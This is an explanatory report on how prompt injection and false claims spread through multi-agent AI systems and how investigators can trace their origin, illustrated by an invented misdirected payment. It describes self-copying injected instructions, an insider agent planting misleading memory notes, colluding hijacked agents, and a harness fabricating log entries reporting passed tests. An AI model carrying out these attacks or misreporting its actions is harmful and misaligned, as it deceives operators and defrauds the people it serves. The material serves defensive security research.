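# Tracing prompt injection and misinformation to their origin in multi-agent AI systems

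## How false or hostile text spreads between agents

Once AI agents have passed a harmful instruction or a false statement among themselves, tracing means working out where it entered the system. This is a fairly new problem in computer security. Companies now connect language models to one another and let them place orders, write code and move money with little supervision. When something goes wrong, the agent that did the damage may have worked exactly as designed, and the text that caused the damage may have entered several steps earlier.

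### Agents and the text between them

An agent here is a language model that can use tools, keep memory or send messages to carry out a task. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The harness is the software around the model that runs the agent, calls its tools and usually writes its log. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it.

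A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages or share memory while working on a task. The agents may have different owners. In *When AI agents interact*, written for Australia's National AI Centre, Solomon (2026) gives the example of a business's agent dealing with a supplier's agent over a purchase order. Solomon notes that the risk can rise in this case because no one organisation governs both agents.

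Text gets from one agent to another by three routes. The simplest is a message. *BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a proposed security framework for agents, defines a message as a sender, a receiver and some content, with no field for where the sender got the content. The second route is shared memory, which is slower because one agent writes a note into a common store and another reads it later as background. The third is a file that another agent saved, or a tool that returns a web page, a database record or another agent's output. Memory makes later investigation harder because, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, an agent can keep acting on a flawed premise long after the original source has gone.

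Harmful text comes in two kinds. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow instructions its user or operator did not give. Misinformation is a false claim that agents accept and repeat, whether or not anyone planted it. For example, the instruction "Approve this candidate" could be a prompt injection, while the claim "this candidate has a doctorate" could be misinformation.

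A language model receives instructions and data in the same form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C uses the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The developer's instruction and the applicant's CV go into one prompt, so a line of hidden text in the CV can work as a second instruction. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases by making the database engine treat user input as data, whatever it contains. A language model has no place to enforce that separation because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Filters can look for text that contains instructions, but a false account number contains none and looks like any other account number.

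### A payment to the wrong account

In an invented example, a manufacturer owes a supplier, Norvik Bearings, €18,400 on invoice 4471. The manufacturer runs three agents, a Reader, a Summariser and a Payer, and also uses a fourth, the Analyst, which another company runs. The Reader fetches the supplier's web page and passes on its text, including the lines "Our bank details have changed. Please pay open invoices to the account ending 7715." The Summariser shortens the page to "Norvik: invoice 4471, €18,400, due Friday. Pay to account ending 7715." The Analyst checks the due date against the manufacturer's cash position and writes "Recommend paying invoice 4471 today: €18,400, account ending 7715." The Payer sends the money to that account, but Norvik's real account ends in 0932.

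The Payer saw only another agent's recommendation, not a web page. The recommendation came in the usual format from the usual sender, and the invoice was real. The summary had omitted the word "changed", which might have prompted a careful clerk to call and check.

That recommendation could have arisen in at least three ways, and the Payer would receive an identical message in each. In the first, a fraudster planted the page. The Reader is then the entry agent, the first in the system to take in the false content, and the Summariser and the Analyst are carriers, which pass content on without having introduced it. In the second, the page gave the right account, but the employee who operates the Summariser had set it up to swap in 7715. In the third, the page and the summary were both correct, but the Analyst confused Norvik's number with one from another supplier's file, and nobody meant any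 harm.

To tell these histories apart, an investigator needs a record of what each agent received and sent, such as the log that the harness usually writes while the agent runs. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of text, and changing one digit of the account number would change it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the public key can check. A signature on the Analyst's recommendation would show that it came from whoever holds the Analyst's key, but the signature would be valid even if the account number were wrong.

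### How far injected instructions travel

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration that instructions can survive several handovers between agents. In its test chains, the first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing a hidden instruction, and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote. One part of the instruction made the agent drop its assigned task, another assigned jobs according to each agent's tools, and a third collected data in a running note. A fourth told the agent to copy the whole text into its output, so the next agent received the attack from another agent instead of from the document. The last agent in the chain left out the copy, which hid the prompt from the user.

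Copying mattered most where agents saw least of one another's work. When every agent could see the full message history, the self-copying attack had a success rate about 14 per cent higher on GPT-4o than a version without the copying step. With partial histories, it did about 20 per cent worse than with full ones, but the version without copying had difficulty spreading past two agents. Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town of ten agents that talked in pairs. One infected agent reached all the others in about five turns if the text inflated the score that decides which memories an agent recalls. Without the inflated score, the infection died out after three turns. Their defence put the sending agent's name in front of each message. This lowered the attack's success by only 5 per cent on its own, but combined with a symbol marking agent-written text, it stopped every attack they tried.

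Those were 2024 models reading documents the researchers had made up. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has since shown self-copying attacks on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent platform. The attacks succeeded in 63 per cent of trials and spread up to five hops, although copies that travelled as plain text degraded as models reworded them.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) mapped a wider range of attack routes, 14 in all, in a system of six agents working on financial documents. An orchestrator divided up the work and assembled the results, while five specialists handled retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Paul and Nandy tried each route with 50 attack texts and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

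| Where the attack enters | Routes | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 3 | text formatted to look like a system instruction | 19% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | an instruction inside a retrieved document | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | a compromised agent's reply carries orders for the next | 31% |
| Cascades through the orchestrator | 3 | one corrupted result spoils the combined answer | 28% |

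The Reader in the payment case is the most exposed agent, since attacks using poisoned documents alone succeeded 48 per cent of the time. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded less often, but input filters at the edge of the system never inspect those messages. These rates are probably high for current systems, because Paul and Nandy reported the worst result among three 2024 models for each route and reworked attack texts that had failed in early rounds. They also tested each route separately, so multiplying the rates would not give the chance that a planted page reaches a Payer.

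Smaller tests suggest the opposite. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), injection mostly failed to extract a secret from agents in a group chat. In one case where an agent did reveal the secret, the two others did not repeat it. In a second set-up, where a root agent directed sub-agents, one prompt failed in all five trials, then succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. Five trials are too few to settle much, but the group chat suggests that agents do not automatically repeat what another agent reveals when it contains no instruction to do so.

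Reports from working systems offer less evidence. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) describes weaknesses in linked agents at organisations including JPMorgan Chase, the security firm Rapid7 and French government bodies. The fear is that one agent could take in an instruction, a second could read it as a legitimate task and a third could carry out an action it has permission for, without any step looking like an attack. The article documents flaws but no actual theft. The most serious flaw was in how a Google tool that connects agents to databases handled web addresses and redirects.

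### How far false claims travel

Newer models resist hidden commands better than they resist false records. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forgeries in a store of files and had two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, answer questions from it. The genuine record stayed in the store, so the right answer was always available. Explicit instructions to automated readers failed wherever the researchers tried them. Forged records often worked, even though most had two warning signs: a date earlier than that of the record they claimed to correct, and a missing catalogue line.

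How often Claude Opus 5 accepted a false claim depended on which model read the forgeries. When Opus 5, the strong model, searched the store itself and found five mutually supporting forgeries, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs and accepted the claim once. When it had to send the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 to search instead, it accepted the claim in 75 of 180 runs. Haiku mentioned the missing provenance in only 96 of those runs, much as the Summariser lost the word "changed". The lost warnings don't fully explain the difference, because Opus 5 still accepted the claim in 21 of the 96 runs where it received the warning. Careful reading also depends on the forgery having detectable flaws. After Wang and Mannby removed both warning signs from one type of forgery, Opus 5 accepted it in 175 of 180 runs with no other agent involved. A well-made fake supplier page could also lack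 such signs.

Once the false claim is in another agent's report, little stops it from spreading. Wang and Mannby simulated a chain in which an attacker misled a worker agent, which then reported to an aggregator, an agent that draws conclusions from other agents' reports. Five aggregators, including Opus 5, repeated the error in 751 of the 757 trials in which the worker was misled. When they were also given the original source, they made no errors in 780 trials. Like the aggregators that repeated the error, the Payer has only the report and not the original source.

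None of this requires an attacker. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that follow the same debate rules and never try to deceive, though some have read a false passage beforehand. The team used a model to write 10,278 misleading passages for 1,142 questions on common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement, and tested three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). For a single agent, a false passage relevant to the question cut accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant or empty text usually lowered it by at most 6 points.

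Three agents then debated for up to five turns, with anywhere from none to all of them misinformed. The debates were compared with a simple majority vote among three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of exposures to the passage. With one misinformed agent, debate did no better than the simple vote, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse when the debaters decided by voting. Debate had seemed robust only because the two agents that were not misinformed outnumbered the third. Discussion did help once most of the group was misinformed, scoring up to 24 points above the simple vote when the debaters voted. But a debate among three misinformed agents still ended 16 to 45 points below one agent that was not misinformed and answered alone.

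Peers that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer no more often than they adopted an uninformed dissenter's. It did harm because it dissented more often and because of when it spoke. Peers adopted its answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, compared with 0 to 17 per cent when it spoke first. All the debates used passages that two other models had checked for their power to mislead, so an average false passage would have a smaller effect. But each agent in the payment chain hears from only one predecessor, so there is no majority to dilute an error.

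A claim can outlast its promoter when other agents store it in memory and publish it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, placed one agent instructed to promote a made-up claim among five honest ones. For ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a simulated web. The promoter published supporting articles there, as did any honest agent that came to accept the claim. The team tested 540 claims on ten models. When asked about the claims without any evidence, the models accepted between 0 and 9.1 per cent of them. After ten rounds in the network, the honest agents accepted between 33.7 and 96.0 per cent, with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 at the low end. Not all of that rise comes from agents influencing one another, because every agent in the network could also find the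 promoter's articles from the first round.

The results after the promoter left matter more for tracing. In trials with two small models, Yu and colleagues removed the promoter at round 5 but left the articles and memories in place. By round 10, acceptance of the claim had moved by no more than 0.8 percentage points. Anyone who began looking for the source then would have found only honest agents still active, some of them publishing in support of the claim. Delay can also mislead a defender who checks straight after an attack into thinking it is over. Techno-Science's *Diese KI-Agenten erkennen die Falle … und tappen trotzdem hinein* describes an experiment with 80 agents in eight simulated worlds, where agents had saved a malicious address to memory and one reopened it about 46 hours later.

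The manufacturer therefore has to work out whether a payment resulted from a fraudster's page, a dishonest employee or an honest mix-up, using a message that fits all three. Zou and colleagues claim that defences against prompt injection cannot reliably determine where malicious content came from without verifiable interaction histories. These are records of what each agent sent, received, read and did, and in what order, that an outsider can check without trusting whoever wrote them. Zou and colleagues also claim that defences against particular attacks are ineffective because such tracing is lacking.

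## What counts as the origin

Even with a complete and trustworthy record of the Norvik payment, the manufacturer would have to decide what counts as the origin. It could be a web page, an agent, a person, one step in the run or a company.

The external source is the place outside the system that held the content before any agent read it. The entry agent is the first agent to take in false or hostile content. The author is whoever wrote the harmful wording, in this case the claim that Norvik's account ends in 7715. The deciding step is the action that determined the outcome. The operator is whoever runs the agent where the problem entered or arose.

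| Meaning of origin | Fraudster's page | Dishonest employee | Honest mix-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| External source | The web page | None: the page gave the right number | Another supplier's file, which was accurate |
| Entry agent | The Reader | The Summariser, through its set-up | None: no agent took in a false claim |
| Author | The fraudster | The employee | The Analyst |
| Deciding step | The summary that left out "changed" (arguable) | The summary with 7715 in it | The Analyst's recommendation |
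| Operator | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, through its employee | The company that runs the Analyst |

The deciding step in the table is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to a correct payment. The Reader copied the fraudster's page faithfully, so the first mistake is arguably the Summariser's. But someone who expects a Reader to question changed bank details would say the Reader made the first mistake, one step earlier.

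Different answers call for different repairs. Blocking the external source would help against the fraudster, but after the mix-up it would only cut the Analyst off from an accurate file. If the fraudster had broken into Norvik's real website, the external source would be Norvik's page, even though Norvik wrote none of the false text. An answer of "none" means an investigator has confirmed that the page gave the right number, which rules out the fraudster's page, while "unknown" means only that nobody could check.

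### Two definitions of the deciding step

Formal definitions of the deciding step come from research on failure attribution, which means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed task, given its log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, start from a failed run $\tau$ and write $Z(\tau)=1$ for failure and $Z(\tau)=0$ for success. They take a mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it and adjust everything after it to fit. The result is a new run, $\tau^{(i,t)}$. If the new run succeeds, the mistake was decisive. Where several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts:

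$$C(\tau)=\{(i,t) : Z(\tau)=1,\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0\}, \qquad (i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t$$

Call this the earliest fix. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest step after which every continuation fails, which one could call the point of no return. Here $\mathcal{T}_{\le t}$ is the run up to and including step $t$, $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t})$ is the set of ways the system could feasibly continue from there, $\oplus$ joins the two parts, and $\Omega$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure (the reverse of $Z$):

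$$t^*=\min\{t : \forall\, \mathcal{T}'\in\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t}),\ \Omega(\mathcal{T}_{\le t}\oplus\mathcal{T}')=0\}$$

A small change to the honest mix-up makes the two differ. Suppose the manufacturer adds a Checker that compares account numbers with a register of suppliers, and the Payer always pays what the Checker approves.

| Step | Action | Would correcting it save the payment? | Could the run still succeed afterwards? |
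|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Reader passes on the page, with 0932 | There is no mistake to correct | Yes |
| 2 | The Summariser repeats 0932 | There is no mistake to correct | Yes |
| 3 | The Analyst writes 7715 | Yes | Yes, the Checker can reject it |
| 4 | The Checker approves 7715 | Yes | No |
| 5 | The Payer sends the money | There is no mistake to correct: it followed its rule | No |

The earliest fix is step 3 and the point of no return is step 4. Chen and colleagues intend this result. In their own example, one agent makes up a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later. They attribute the failure to the verifier because the system could have recovered until then. This attribution is sensible for someone repairing the system, but it is a poor guide to where 7715 came from, since the Checker never introduced the number.

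If success was possible at the start, the point of no return can't come before the earliest fix, because the action that ended the last chance of success is itself a mistake that a correction would have reversed. But both definitions require judgements that can't be made from a log alone. The earliest fix depends on what happens after the correction. *ReCast* (2026), a method for failure attribution, runs the system again from the corrected step, so a later agent could fail for an unrelated reason and hide a real mistake. The point of no return depends on what counts as "feasible". Language models choose their words partly at random, so a Payer might refuse an approved payment once in ten thousand runs. If such a rare refusal counts as feasible, no failure is inevitable until the money has gone.

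Picking the earliest candidate guarantees one answer, but it doesn't show that the failure had one cause. *ReCast* describes its root cause as unique "by definition", and *StepFinder* (2026) defends the same choice with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. The case against automatically blaming the last step is better supported. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the step where the failure becomes visible as only a starting point for working backwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause". In the payment case, blaming the last visible error would mean blaming the Payer.

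*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that looking for a single deciding step is a mistake. Three experts reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three experts, and 56.1 per cent were marked by only one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one analyst may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

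The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement than naming one. TraceElephant's annotators had to name a single step, and their first-round agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the responsible agent, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All these runs were ordinary failed tasks without an attacker. Experts may disagree about which step decided the Norvik payment, but there is a factual answer to which agent first read the fraudster's page.

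### Malicious agents, hijacked agents and carriers

Once the operator knows which agent to look at, what to do with it depends on whether the agent is malicious, hijacked or a carrier. An agent is malicious if someone set it up to cause the harm, as the dishonest employee did with the Summariser. A hijacked agent was set up honestly but follows instructions that somebody else slipped into its input. A carrier only passes content on, as the Analyst did when the fraudster wrote the page.

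The operator should shut a malicious agent down, cancel its keys and permissions and find out who configured it, because a restart from the same set-up would bring the fault back. The operator can restart a hijacked agent from a clean set-up after clearing the injected text from its input and memory and blocking the source. A carrier can usually keep running, but the operator needs to correct the false claim in its output and wherever later agents have repeated it.

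*INFA-Guard* (2026), a proposed defence, makes a similar division. It replaces attacking agents but only corrects the honest agents they have persuaded. It also uses the persuaded agents to help locate attackers, which are more likely to be among their neighbours.

*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates "explicit colluders", which deceive on purpose, from "implicit colluders", which sincerely believe a false conclusion and pass it on. An implicit colluder may have drawn that conclusion itself, but it needs correction rather than removal. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls agents malicious when an attacker controls them through prompt injection. Under this report's definitions, those agents are hijacked. If an operator replaced them without removing the injected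 text, it could hijack the replacements too.

### When several agents build one deception

A false conclusion can also come from messages that are all true. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, built a team of agents to mislead other agents in this way. A Writer uses real reports to draft a story that favours a chosen rumour. An Editor cuts the story into separate posts and orders them. A Director checks every post against the source records and asks for revisions. Fake accounts then publish the posts, which do not state the rumour as fact. In one example, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene when the Charlie Hebdo attack began, and later reported his death. The agent reading them concluded that he was the first victim, which the posts did not establish.

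The team tried 1,090 rumours from six news events on 14 models, with five runs for each rumour and model. An agent counted as accepting a rumour if it went beyond its evidence, whether or not the rumour was false. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65 per cent of the time. Even with a judge that saw the posts and the reports of all five runs, acceptance was still between 57.7 and 69.5 per cent across the groups of models.

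Hu and colleagues then looked for the most influential post in each of a separate set of 223 misleading feeds. They measured how strongly each post moved a model towards the rumour when the model saw it alone, and deleted the strongest one. On average, across six models, this reversed the verdict in 15.5 per cent of feeds, compared with 4.8 per cent for deleting another post at random. The 15.5 per cent is a share of all the feeds, including any whose rumour the model had already rejected, so the effect on accepted rumours could be larger. Moving the strongest posts into 349 ordinary feeds about the same events didn't consistently raise belief in the rumour, so a post that was influential in one feed could have little effect in another.

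No single post is the origin here, and an investigator who checked them one by one would clear them all. The first agent to state the unsupported conclusion is the one that read the posts, though a single party may still have arranged them. For Norvik, one page might truthfully report that the company has changed banks, and another that a bearings supplier has a new account ending in 7715. The investigator should list both pages and the link that neither established. The findings should also include any evidence that the same people published both pages, or note its absence.

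Cooperating agents can also argue openly for the same falsehood. In the attack that Luo and colleagues designed, each hijacked agent in a debate reads what its allies said in the previous round, and a model judges whether their case is strong. The agent endorses a strong case to suggest a consensus, and otherwise adds a new argument. The attack succeeded more often when hijacked agents cooperated than when they acted independently, by 0.25 to 15.25 percentage points across all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. The largest rise, from 43.75 to 59 per cent, was for GPT-5-Nano on general-knowledge questions.

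When agents cooperate in this way, a run can have no deciding step. Suppose three hijacked agents push the same wrong answer and any two would have been enough. If the investigator corrects any one of them and lets the rest run again, the failure remains. When no single correction can undo a failure, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the action whose correction would reduce the failure most. This identifies one agent, but if all three contributed equally, the choice is arbitrary.

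The opposite can also happen. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes attacks whose parts are harmless until they meet at one compromised agent. Removing either part would have prevented the harm, so the rule of taking the earliest would leave one out of the report. In both cases, the investigator should name the whole set and say whether the attack needed all of it or only some.

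### When the attacker acted in an earlier task

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that an attacker can install harmful content weeks before it takes effect. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, show how an insider with only an ordinary role in the team could do this.

In the experiment, three agents answered multiple-choice questions by debating for two rounds and voting. The system saved the full discussion whenever the team was right, and before each new question it showed the agents the three most similar discussions from memory. One agent, the insider, aimed to make the team choose a specific wrong answer to a later question. In up to three of the ten earlier tasks, it did its normal work and added a note to its answer. The note described the later question, offered a "correction"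 that pointed to the wrong answer, and limited the correction to that question. The note therefore did no harm at the time, and the system saved it with the rest of the discussion when the team answered correctly.

The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-5.4-nano agents switched to the insider's wrong answer, out of those the team got right without an attack.

| Question set | Planted note, insider still present | Planted note, insider gone | Insider argues, no planted note |
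|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | 32.5% | 22.9% | 3.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.5% | 60.2% | 18.1% |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 79.1% | 49.3% | 11.9% |

The same correction was far more persuasive as part of a past success than as one colleague's opinion. In one medical case, an honest agent identified the problem drug but still followed the planted note. A more selective memory system reduced attack success rates to between 22.2 and 39.5 per cent with an insider, and to between 9.9 and 18.4 per cent without one. Ahn and Chang also had another agent audit the discussions afterwards. Even if every attack it flagged counts as a failure, 67.2 per cent still succeeded on the medical questions with the simpler memory.

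The insider knew the order of the tasks and the exact question to come, which is an unusual advantage. But a supplier's invoices are easier to predict than exam questions, so an insider among the payment agents could plant a note about Norvik's account while handling another supplier's bill.

This attack does have a single author and, where it used one note, a single point of entry, but both may be missing from the log of the failed task. Both definitions of the deciding step are limited to one run, so applying them to that log would identify either an honest agent that trusted its memory or the vote. The insider may have left by then, and nobody would have a reason to examine the earlier task because it succeeded. The investigator has to trace the memory record back to the task that produced it and the agent that wrote the passage in question, because attributing it to "the team's past experience"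 doesn't identify who wrote it. If the earlier log no longer exists, the finding should be that the record is the earliest known point and its author is unknown.

### Small errors that turn into agreement

Sometimes there is no attacker to find. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, study how one small false claim becomes something a whole group of agents relies on. They write $s_i(t)$ for the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$, and $S(t)$ for the average over all the agents. The group has reached a false consensus when $S(t)$ rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. From one round to the next,

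$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\,s_i(t)+\bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j\in N(i)}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of agents that agent $i$ hears from, $\beta$ is the chance that one of them passes the claim on in a round, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it. The first term covers agents that keep believing the claim and the second covers new believers. Hearing it from several colleagues raises the chance of adopting it, even if they all got it from the same place.

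From this, Xie and colleagues derive that a small error will grow early on if $\beta\rho(A)>\delta$, though they treat this condition as a rough guide. Here $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius of the table of who sends to whom, measures how strongly the network feeds messages back to earlier agents. It is zero for a one-way chain like the one from the Reader to the Payer, so the condition never holds there, even though a false account number can still travel the whole length. The warning applies to groups in which messages can return to agents that have already handled them.

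To test how errors spread, researchers put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions on six widely used agent frameworks. On five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. The notice imitated an innocent mistake, but the researchers planted it, so the test measures how far a small error can spread, not how often agents make one.

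On two frameworks in which a coordinator sits between the workers, an error that began with the coordinator reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker infected 9.7 per cent of them on one framework and 15.9 per cent on the other. If a worker's error does spread, it began with the worker but reached everyone else because the coordinator accepted it. An investigator should report both the worker's error and the coordinator's acceptance of it.

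Each of these runs had a single origin, the planted notice, but an error in ordinary work may not have one. Suppose the Reader misses a footnote that dates a bank form to last year, the Summariser drops the word "draft", and the Analyst describes the account as confirmed. Each mistake is minor, and without any one of them the money might have gone to the right place. The investigator should then report that there was no single origin and list all three steps with a reason for each, much as In and colleagues rank the steps their experts marked. If the report named only the Reader because it came first, the operators would have no reason to fix the Summariser or the Analyst.

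## When a record of interactions can be verified

So far, we have assumed that the investigator of the Norvik payment knows what each agent received and sent. In practice, the investigator may have only the agents' own accounts, or a log that one of the suspects wrote.

### Why unsigned accounts can't settle a dispute

Suppose the Payer asks where account 7715 came from. The Summariser answers that the Reader sent it, but the Reader answers that it sent 0932. The message was unsigned and nobody else saw it, so the Reader may have sent 7715, or it may have sent 0932 and the Summariser changed it.

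| | The Reader sent the false number | The Summariser altered the number |
|---|---|---|
| What the Reader sent | 7715 | 0932 |
| What the Summariser passed on | 7715 | 7715 |
| What the Summariser answers | "The Reader sent 7715" | "The Reader sent 7715" |
| What the Reader answers | "I sent 0932" | "I sent 0932" |

The histories differ only in the first row, which the Payer can't observe, so any procedure for naming the culprit has to work from the other three rows. Because those rows are identical, a deterministic procedure gives the same answer in both histories and is wrong in one of them. A procedure that guesses can't be right more than half the time in both histories, because if it names the Reader with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ in the first and at most $1-p$ in the second.

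Asking more questions does not help if the culprit answers each one as an honest agent would. Even if neither agent is dishonest, a language model may misreport a message it sent once that message is no longer in its context.

The argument assumes that no outside evidence exists. A copy of the message in a trustworthy network log would settle the dispute. A saved copy of the web page showing 0932 would make the Reader's account more likely, but the Reader could still have sent something else. So Zou and colleagues are right that tracing needs a verifiable history when two agents dispute a message that only they saw, but the argument doesn't show that tracing always needs one.

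*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the same situation with a commander and two lieutenants. One lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, then hears from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander gave two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. The paper calls a message oral if the sender has complete control over its contents, as is the case with ordinary messages between computers.

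"The Byzantine Generals Problem" requires all loyal lieutenants to follow the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal. The paper shows that with oral messages this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so the smallest group that can cope with one traitor has four generals.

Agreement doesn't reveal the traitor, however. Suppose a commander sends orders to three lieutenants, who then compare what they heard. Two report "attack" and the third reports "retreat". The loyal lieutenants can follow the majority and attack, but they don't know whether the third is lying or received a different order. Similarly, a vote among agents might stop a false account number without showing who introduced it. These voting methods also need the commander to give the order to several lieutenants. In the payment chain, only the Summariser hears from the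 Reader, so adding agents after the Summariser would give the investigator no new evidence about what the Reader sent.

### What signatures add

Lamport and colleagues then allowed the generals to sign their messages. They assumed that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or change a signed message without detection, and that anyone can check a signature. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants discover this when they compare them. Under these assumptions, the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

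Signatures would also distinguish between the two histories in the payment case. Suppose the Reader must sign every message, and the Summariser must keep each message it receives and ignore any without a signature. If the Summariser can produce the number 7715 with the Reader's signature on it, that disproves the Reader's denial. If it can't, the Summariser altered the number, accepted an unsigned message or failed to keep a signed one. All three break the rules, so the investigator knows to examine the Summariser next.

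A signature shows which agent sent a message only if no one else can sign with that agent's key. Lamport and colleagues assume nothing about a traitor's signature, so one traitor may forge another's. A dishonest Reader could likewise lend its key to the Summariser, which could then sign as the Reader. If one harness holds both agents' keys, its operator can sign as either, and an outsider who distrusts the operator can't tell from the signatures which agent sent a message.

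Anyone who has seen a signed message can copy it, so a fraudster could reuse an old payment instruction along with its valid signature. Lamport and colleagues recommend adding a sequence number to each message so that no two are the same. For an invoice, the signed text could include the invoice number and date. A signature also doesn't show that a message arrived. If the Reader claims that it sent a correction, the investigator needs a signed receipt from the Summariser to confirm delivery.

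Most importantly for prompt injection, a hijacked agent's messages still carry valid signatures. If text on the fraudster's page takes over the Reader, the Reader's harness signs the message containing 7715 with the genuine key. Lamport and colleagues make a similar point about faulty sensors. Their method ensures that every processor uses the same reading, but that reading may be meaningless.

### Five properties of a record

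A log can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. The table lists five properties and, for each, a version of the Norvik log that lacks only that property.

| Property | Meaning | A log that lacks only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Each entry comes from the party it names | The Summariser writes the Reader's entry for it, accurately, using a key they share |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed an entry since its author wrote it | A week later, an employee adds the correct invoice number to the Payer's entry |
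| Completeness | No relevant event is missing | The Reader also read a second page, and the log has no entry for it |
| Order | The log shows the sequence in which events happened | The log puts the Analyst's first use of 7715 before the Summariser's, though it came after |
| Truth | Each entry describes what happened in the run | The Payer's entry reads "checked 7715 against the supplier register", but the Payer made no check |

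The employee's edit is harmless, but an outsider who finds that somebody has changed the log can't tell whether the edit was harmless. The ordering error is more serious because it makes the Analyst look like the source of the number.

An entry in the record is true if it matches what happened during the run. If the page gave account 7715 and the Reader's entry records that, the entry is true even though the account isn't Norvik's. Tracing depends on this kind of truth because it lets an investigator follow a false claim back through accurate entries.

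Signatures help verify authorship and integrity. A hash chain, a log in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before, helps verify integrity and order. If somebody edits the second entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the third. But whoever keeps the log can edit the second entry and then recalculate all the later fingerprints. To catch this, somebody else must already hold a copy of a later fingerprint. The chain also records only the order in which the harness wrote the entries, which may differ from the order of events.

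A record's completeness is harder to establish. Numbering the messages can reveal that one is missing, but a harness that leaves out an event can also avoid giving it a number. These checks don't establish that an entry is true, since a false entry can have a valid signature, a place in an unbroken chain and the right number.

### Who writes the log

In most agent systems, only the harness writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone who wasn't present could check such a record. The title refers to the courtroom idea that a party's account of its own conduct doesn't prove what it did.

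The team looked through the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that the framework could only add to, and one of these also calculated a checksum, a kind of fingerprint, over its log. The other thirteen had neither. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second company's model also found no framework with such a record. The audit covered only public code, mostly for coding agents, so it excluded closed products such as Claude Code. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on agent records and likewise found little reporting of protection against tampering.

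Adding a hash chain would be the easiest improvement, so Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a coding agent, and made its harness write false records during the run. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, which reported that all the tests had passed. The chain still verified in all 28 runs, correctly showing that nobody had changed the false records after the harness wrote them.

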